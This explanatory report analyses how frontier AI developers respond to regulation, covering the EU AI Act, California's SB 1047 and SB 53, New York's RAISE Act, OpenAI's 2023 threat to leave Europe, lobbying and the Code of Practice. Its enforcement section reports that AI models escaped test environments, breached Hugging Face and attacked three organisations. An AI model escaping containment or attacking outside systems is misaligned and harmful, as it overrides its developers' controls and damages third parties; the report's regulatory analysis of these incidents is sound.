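# How frontier AI developers respond to regulation: relocation, arbitrage and lobbying

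## The rules and the choices open to a developer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks from written instructions. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows legislation in the US states, gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples when California passed a law for such companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists all three, along with Amazon and the French company Mistral AI, among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that follow the Code, a voluntary document from July 2025, can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

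Since 2023 the EU, California and New York have all worked on rules for frontier AI developers. Developers have responded by complying, threatening to leave, holding products back, lobbying, paying for election campaigns and sometimes asking for regulation themselves. Legislators drafting a rule have to guess which of these responses it will provoke, because the response affects how much of the draft survives and whom the final rule binds.

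*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for treating these companies separately. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It argued that such abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The concern about spread is greatest for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the idea of regulating frontier AI came partly from inside the industry,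 though their participation did not commit their employers.

### Use, model or company

A legislature can regulate the uses of AI, the model itself, or the company that develops it. Much of the AI Act regulates uses. It bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and it sets heavier duties for uses such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. The law firm Foley & Lardner, comparing Colorado's approach with California's, noted that Colorado also regulated by business sector or application. Rules about uses fit general-purpose models poorly, because the same model can write a poem and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which it is doing.

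A law that regulates models needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Article 51 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold belongs among the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties for models. The Commission can also put a model in that category by its own decision, so a developer that stays under the threshold may still face those duties.

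Compute is only a proxy for a model's danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial way to identify the models worth watching, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. They also acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts. Thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, and both the EU and California have provided for revising theirs.

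The test for companies is simpler and is based on revenue. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same figure. Both laws count affiliates' revenue, so a high-revenue company cannot avoid the heavier duties by placing its model in a small subsidiary. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

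SB 1047, California's earlier attempt, also combined compute with money, but its test used the cost of training rather than what the company earned (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

| Rule | Dates | Threshold | Main duties | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | All general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity above the threshold | Eduverse |
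| California SB 1047 | Governor's veto on 29 September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Before training: a means of full shutdown and a written safety protocol | AGORA |
| California SB 53 | Signature on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | AGORA |
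| New York RAISE Act | Signature on 19 December 2025; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same publications, incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement filed with the state | New York State Senate |

The European rules exempt developers from supplying the technical documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public. They lose this exemption once the model falls into the systemic-risk category.

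State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, but they impose different duties. SB 1047 would have imposed its duties before a developer began to train a model, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. After vetoing it, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to design a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, the law that followed, mostly requires a large developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Its opening findings state that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so complying costs them fairly little. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own rules, a cautious lawyer has some reason to keep them vague.

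The EU's maximum fines are far higher than California's or New York's. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that California counts as "large", a single maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

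### Where a company sits and where it sells

Some rules, such as a state payroll tax or a permit for a data centre, depend on where a company is located. A company that moves its staff or its building elsewhere no longer owes the tax or needs the permit. A market-access rule applies to anyone who offers a product in a territory, wherever they have their headquarters, so a company can avoid it only by giving up its customers there.

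The AI Act regulates access to the EU market. Article 2, in the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that place general-purpose models on that market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model through downloads, cloud services or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). Internal use also counts if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas or Singapore would therefore owe the same duties as before if Europeans could still use its model.

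A developer also cannot get a more lenient regulator for its duties on general-purpose models by choosing Dublin over Paris for its EU office. The Commission alone supervises these models, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates.

New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that closed its New York laboratory would still be covered if its models were deployed or operating there. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and does not mention where it is based. The courts would have to decide how far California could enforce the law against a company with no office or customers there, but the large American developers are hardly in that position.

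All this makes relocation a weaker response to the main AI rules, but the rules still have gaps. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note that some commentators see the AI Act's reach beyond Europe as an attempt to prevent arbitrage by relocation, but argue that companies can still find similar openings, for instance by distancing a model from the EU market on paper.

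### The possible responses

A developer that faces a new rule has roughly ten options, and can use several at once.

- Comply: do what the rule requires.
- Threaten to exit: announce that the company will stop serving a market, or leave a territory, if the rule passes.
- Withdraw in part: keep some products or features out of the territory and go on selling the rest.
- Relocate: move offices, staff, training or the legal seat to a place with lighter rules. When regulated activity moves this way, the result is regulatory flight.
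- Fit the product under a definition: design, train or describe a model so that a lighter category covers it.
- Lobby: persuade legislators or officials to weaken, delay or drop the rule.
- Change the deciding authority: take the matter to another level of government. In the United States this usually means asking for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- Spend on elections: back friendly candidates and oppose others, often through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates.
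- Sue: ask a court to strike the rule down or read it narrowly.
- Ask for rules: propose or endorse regulation, out of conviction or because it would burden rivals more. Where regulation bends to serve the companies under it, economists speak of regulatory capture.

Fitting a product under a legal definition can look like compliance to outsiders. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business or product so that a lighter rule applies while the substance stays the same. Avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", is conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

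The US Environmental Protection Agency set stricter requirements for passenger cars than for light trucks. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a small 2001 model so that the distance between its wheels classified it as a light truck, although it was in substance a car. This is arbitrage, because the lighter rule applied to much the same product. It is also avoision, because Chrysler changed how the car was classified when the agency wanted cleaner cars. Falsifying the measurements would have been plain evasion, while building a car that met the stricter requirements would have been unobjectionable.

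Yew and colleagues counted conduct as avoision of the AI Act only if it kept to the letter of the law, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the company. They found little documented avoision of the Act in 2025, when companies were still working out how to respond, so they relied heavily on older cases like Chrysler's. Those cases show that companies practise avoision when being in a particular category is worth money, but they don't show how often AI developers do it.

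### How a developer chooses

Yew and colleagues assume that firms tend to take the least costly path. That seems roughly right, provided "cost" includes more than legal bills. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. A sum of €400,000 is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. A 17 percent increase would be significant for a frontier model, but it is doubtful that the estimate applies to one, because the cost of documentation and testing does not rise in proportion to the cost of computing.

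Delay can matter more than either. A duty that applies before training, as in SB 1047, can hold up a product while competitors release theirs, whereas a duty to publish a report on release day, as in SB 53, causes very little delay. Developers also face the burden of disclosure and the risk that once one legislature passes a rule, others will copy it.

Against these a company sets the chance of changing the rule. Suppose that compliance would cost C, that a campaign against the rule costs L and succeeds with probability p, and that a failed campaign still postpones the rule long enough to save D. The campaign pays if

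p × C + (1 − p) × D > L.

Using invented figures of $50 million for C, $5 million for L and $2 million for D, a campaign is worth running if its chance of success is above about 6 percent. A company can therefore rationally fight a rule even if it expects to lose, while preparing to comply.

The chance of changing a rule is rarely negligible, because rules stay open to change for a long time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amendment delayed this until January 2027. The amendment also brought the law closer to California's, according to the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the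 RAISE Act*. For about a year and a half after the vote, either the text could still change or the duties had not yet begun.

A developer deciding whether to leave a market must weigh the sales it would lose against the penalties it would avoid. An imaginary developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, 15 percent of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €300 million under the 3 percent rule, while leaving would give up €1.5 billion in sales every year. The lost profits would be smaller than the lost sales, and a company might fear repeated fines or orders to change its model, but the gap is wide enough that a regulator should doubt most threats to leave. A company still loses almost nothing by making the threat, and the officials who hear it usually cannot see the company's accounts for their market.

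## OpenAI's threat to leave the European Union in 2023

In May 2023, while the EU was still writing the AI Act, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, threatened to leave the EU, then withdrew the threat two days later. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal mainly regulated uses of AI, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to amend the proposal and agree on a common text.

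In late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the hard questions to the Commission, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, proposed going further and classing any system that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk.

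### The threat and its reversal

On 24 May 2023, while touring Europe, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at University College London and then talked to reporters. Eight days earlier, he had urged the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", because there were "technical limits to what's possible". Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman objected mainly to the high-risk designation, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that the details mattered. He told Reuters, in remarks carried by the Daily Sabah, that the draft "would be over-regulating", "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

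Some reports, including Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*, instead attributed the threat to a proposed requirement to disclose copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI may well have disliked both provisions, but there is better evidence that the high-risk designation prompted the threat, since Altman spoke about it himself and his company had opposed it since 2022.

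When Altman threatened to leave, the Parliament had already largely given up the high-risk designation he objected to, although the version from the Council, the EU's other legislative body, was still under consideration. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Parliament's new draft created a separate category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that other companies can adapt to many tasks. These would not automatically count as high-risk, but their providers would have to show the authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

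The replies were hostile. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Tudorache told Reuters that he did not expect the law to be diluted, and he invited Altman to the Parliament. Two sources said that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels that week. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who had worked on the draft, said that legislators should not let American companies blackmail them. She added that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems were not fit for the European market. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky expected some amendments but no change of direction. Breton did offer one softer option, a voluntary pact for the period before the law took effect, Malay Mail (2023) reported.

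On 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here and of course [had] no plans to leave" (ITPro, *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations*, 2023). No legislator had publicly offered him anything since the threat. The episode brought OpenAI a few days of bad headlines and lost it some goodwill among the people writing the law.

### What OpenAI had asked for in private

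OpenAI had been lobbying on the AI Act for almost a year when it made the threat. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on documents the Commission released under freedom of information rules, reports that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They expressed concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with four main requests.

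OpenAI's first objection concerned an exemption in a Council draft. A provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the high-risk rules if its instructions excluded high-risk uses, but it lost the exemption if it had reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI argued, with some justification, that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

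The Act as adopted gives general-purpose models their own chapter and does not class them as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI wanted most. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of the most capable models must instead assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. OpenAI had offered assessment and mitigation in exchange for an exemption, and the law made something similar compulsory.

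OpenAI's second request was to drop a parliamentary amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text could pass for human writing. OpenAI argued that the Act's separate article on labelling AI-generated content was enough. The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Perrigo's article calls that text final, but it was the Parliament's negotiating position, and negotiations continued until December.

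OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates without repeating the conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. This request mattered less once general-purpose models had their own rules. The company acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment might not apply to it as a provider of general-purpose AI, only to high-risk applications that it or its customers built.

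OpenAI's last request was to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment. It did not want help with drafting a job advertisement or an exam question to count as high-risk, and suggested confining the categories to uses that materially affect a person's opportunities. The adopted provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, comes close to this. It exempts a system in a listed field if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption has limits that OpenAI had not proposed. A provider relying on it must document its reasoning and register, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

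OpenAI got much of what it asked for, but it was not solely responsible. Google and Microsoft had also argued against burdening general-purpose systems, and many other firms wanted a way out of the high-risk categories. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings about AI between members of the Parliament and outside parties in March 2023. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had four of them. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and had supported the new category of foundation models.

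Ordinary lobbying explains these concessions better than the threat does. OpenAI made its requests eight months before Altman spoke in London, and the Parliament had already redrafted its rules for general-purpose systems when he spoke.

### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

The dispute resumed that autumn, when negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were discussing a tiered scheme with stricter duties for the most capable foundation models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a Council working group on 9 November, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most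 a 10 percent chance. IAPP, which interviewed him, reported in *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that France and Germany led the opposition, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" for each model, describing its capabilities, limits and safety test results. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches. The three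 governments also opposed having two tiers of foundation model.

Two start-ups had lobbied hard for this outcome. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, had about 20 employees and was advised by Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. O had called for more regulation while in office, but by 2023 he was writing that the Parliament's provisions amounted to a ban on European language models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications rather than models, which became the central argument of the non-paper. Microsoft had already made the same argument to the Commission in March, but the start-ups could present it as a defence of European industry.

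That defence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies were negotiating the partnership while Mistral was lobbying on the Act. Some members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into the overlap, though it does not show that Mistral was acting on Microsoft's behalf.

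The Parliament refused to give way on binding rules. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, and Benifei used the turmoil to argue that the EU could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", as Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) reported. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

Corporate Europe Observatory regards that deal as a victory for the industry. The Parliament lost most of the obligations it had proposed for all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights, and most developers were left with transparency duties. The law also departs from the non-paper by setting two tiers and giving the Commission power to fine developers. Self-regulation survived in reduced form as the voluntary Code of Practice, but a developer that rejects the code must still show the Commission that it meets its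 duties by other means.

The start-ups had little to complain about in the final Act. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called it "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was fine. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the compute threshold in March 2024, so the stricter tier at first applied to OpenAI but not to Mistral. The campaign in Paris and Berlin had achieved more than Altman's threat because the governments there wanted AI industries of their own and had votes in the Council.

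### When leaving would pay

A developer that stays in a market earns its profit there and bears the cost of the rules. One that leaves loses the profit and also strengthens the rivals that remain. Leaving therefore pays only if

K + q × F > P + R.

K is the added yearly cost of compliance, F is the fine, and q is the chance of incurring it. P is the yearly profit from the market before these costs, and R is the value lost to rivals who stay, for instance when a multinational customer switches to a supplier it can use everywhere.

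P is European sales minus the cost of serving European customers. It excludes the cost of training the model, which a frontier developer pays whether or not it sells in Europe, so P can be large even at a company that loses money overall. K can include costs outside Europe, since a trade secret disclosed in Europe is disclosed to competitors everywhere.

This example uses the same imaginary developer as the previous section, with €10 billion in worldwide turnover. We assume that it keeps 40 percent of its European sales as profit in this sense. Its maximum fine, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is €300 million. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of euros per year.

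| Case | Compliance (K) | Expected fine (q × F) | EU profit (P) | Loss to rivals (R) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of turnover from the EU, one-in-five chance of the maximum fine | 100 | 60 | 600 | 200 | Stay |
| 15% of turnover from the EU, maximum fine every year | 100 | 300 | 600 | 200 | Stay |
| 2% of turnover from the EU, one-in-five chance of the maximum fine | 100 | 60 | 80 | 30 | Leave |

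If both were fined the maximum every year, the developer with a substantial European business would stay and the one with a small European business would leave, because the fine depends on worldwide turnover while the profit at stake depends on European sales. At a 40 percent margin, a maximum fine every year would alone exceed the European profit of any company that earned less than 7.5 percent of its turnover in the EU. Actual fines should be well below the maximum. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments made under a code of practice, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine.

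OpenAI's European profits in 2023 are not public, but its behaviour suggested that it meant to stay. Altman said on the same tour that he was looking for a site for a research and engineering office in Europe, according to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe*. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT earlier that spring, OpenAI explained how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, added an age check and returned to Italy. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Reuters that the EU, with nearly 500 million people, was too important economically for OpenAI to abandon.

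A threat to withhold a single product is easier to believe than a threat to leave a market, because the company gives up much less. Several developers later withheld individual products in Europe.

### A technical limit or a bargaining position

Altman may have meant what he said. His statement was conditional, he promised twice to try to comply, and he said technical limits might prevent it. If a company cannot meet a requirement however much it spends, it has to change the product, break the law or leave, and the profit at stake hardly matters. The high-risk rules were also a poor fit for a model whose provider cannot foresee every use, as OpenAI had argued in 2022.

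A Stanford University study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites gives some support for this. It found that providers of foundation models largely failed to meet the requirements the Parliament had proposed. But the failures it describes are mostly failures to disclose information about things such as training data and computing power, which a company may withhold by choice.

OpenAI's own conduct suggests that technical obstacles were not the reason for the threat. In its white paper, OpenAI complained of burdens and bad incentives but did not call compliance impossible, and said that its existing practices already reflected many of the Act's requirements. On the day of the threat, Altman told Reuters that he expected the draft to soften. The text did not change between 24 and 26 May, so any technical obstacle remained when he announced that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

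OpenAI now publishes summaries of the content used to train its models, as the Act requires, and OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) states that the company was the first US-based developer to sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI could evidently meet the duties that legislators adopted, but it is unknown whether it could have met the high-risk requirements for a general-purpose model, because the final law never imposed them on such models as a class.

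## Europe after the AI Act passed: withheld models, a refused code and a delay

The large American developers stayed in the EU after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although OpenAI had threatened in 2023 to leave. Several companies held back individual products, usually because of data protection or competition law. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. American and European companies also asked for a delay, and in June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules but left the duties on frontier models in place.

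### Products withheld or late

In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The commission supervises Meta for the whole EU under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Meta agreed and put off the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying it would be second-rate without local data. A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, everywhere except the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

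According to Axios, Meta's complaint was about the GDPR and the company's use of European data for training, although the announcement looked like a protest against the AI Act, which the EU had published only days earlier. Meta still planned to release the model in the United Kingdom, where data protection law is almost identical, because it saw less uncertainty there. Meta objected more to how EU authorities were applying the law than to its text.

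The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied the rights to its multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion did not apply to the text-only models or to Europeans using finished products that contained the multimodal ones. A company based in Boston could therefore sell customers in Berlin an image-reading assistant that the terms barred a Berlin company from building.

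Withholding the models mostly hurt European developers and researchers. Meta lost no sales because it gave the models away, and it kept selling advertising to Europeans.

The exclusion could also affect who owes duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market and another company then builds the model into a product for that market, the second company counts as the model's provider. Llama's terms probably do not meet this test, because they let Europeans use the model through other companies' products. A stricter exclusion could shift the duties to a customer, much like the distancing on paper that Yew and colleagues described.

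Other companies also launched products late in the EU, for different reasons.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Law at issue | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | Data protection | July 2023 |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | Data protection | March 2025, text only at first |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Data protection, by Meta's account | Licence excludes EU developers |
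| OpenAI's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | None named | October 2024 |
| Apple's iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Still absent at the end of 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Digital Markets Act | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | None named | February 2025 |

Apple is not a frontier developer in the sense used here, but its case shows how a company can use a delay in an argument about a law other than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let rivals' products work with its own. Apple withheld features in the EU, arguing that this requirement could compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, took the decision as an admission that the features would have shut out competitors.

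The shorter delays are weak evidence that companies were responding to regulation of any kind. Companies also stagger launches because they lack computing capacity or have not finished testing in other languages. OpenAI's voice mode reached the EU about four weeks after its wider release, a delay that could have happened without any European rule.

Meta's case is stronger evidence, because the authorities did change their position. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities accepted, in a joint opinion on AI models, that a developer could in principle rely on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, to train on personal data. Meta AI launched in Europe the following March, and in April Meta announced that it would resume its training plans and let users object. But it kept the exclusion for EU developers when it released Llama 4 that month. Every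 Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the exclusion now covered the whole family. The dispute over training data was close to settled by then, so data protection may not have been Meta's only reason for the exclusion.

The Commission's wider "Digital Omnibus" package of November 2025 also addressed Meta's complaint, proposing to write the legitimate-interest ground for AI development into the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments when the AI part of the package became law. Many other companies had asked for the same clarification, so the withheld models alone do not explain the proposal.

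### Who signed the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Developers had some grounds for complaining of uncertainty that summer, because the Code was more than two months past the Act's deadline and came out only 23 days before the duties began.

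Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the five companies above were still listed, as was Anthropic. The list included no major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

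Some companies signed the Code without enthusiasm. Google agreed to comply but kept criticising the rules. When its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced the signature, he warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and said that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the Code. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went well beyond the Act. He also pointed to a letter in which European companies had asked for a delay.

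The second objection is more serious, because a voluntary code that the regulator uses as its benchmark can become compulsory in practice, even where it demands more than the law. The first is harder to accept, because a developer that refuses the Code has less guidance on what the Commission will consider sufficient.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet its legal duties under the Act, and it has more paperwork. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The company must also explain how those measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's. It may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about its methods. If a company has signed, the Commission focuses on whether it is following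 the Code.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety but called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). The copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to respect machine-readable instructions from websites not to collect their content. A company that trains on large amounts of web data has an obvious reason to avoid that commitment.

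The safety chapter probably required less new work from xAI, since the company had already drafted a risk management framework. Signing the chapter made it easier for xAI to show that it complies with the systemic-risk duties. The company must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta's refusal may matter more now than it did in 2025. Constantin reported in October 2026 that Meta considers its Muse Wonder model a match for ChatGPT and Claude (*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

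### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the office's powers took effect. Three weeks later, on 24 August, the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that he had found the office very cooperative before its powers began, and he took the requests to mean that it now expected providers to be ready. His firm represents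 model providers in the EU, which gives him direct experience of the office but also a business interest in companies taking the requests seriously.

The first hard case had already begun in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

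The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

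On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this scrutiny even though both had signed the whole Code.

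Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law extends that far. If the exemption does cover them, a developer could do its most hazardous testing before a model goes on the market, with very few obligations to the Commission. The companies would benefit without changing their practices, since they already test their models before release.

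Outside groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders to use every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used. Checking those declarations would be difficult for a team of 36, and the groups argued that the EU needs the means to do it.

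### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed its changes to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

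| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
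| Enforcement of those model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

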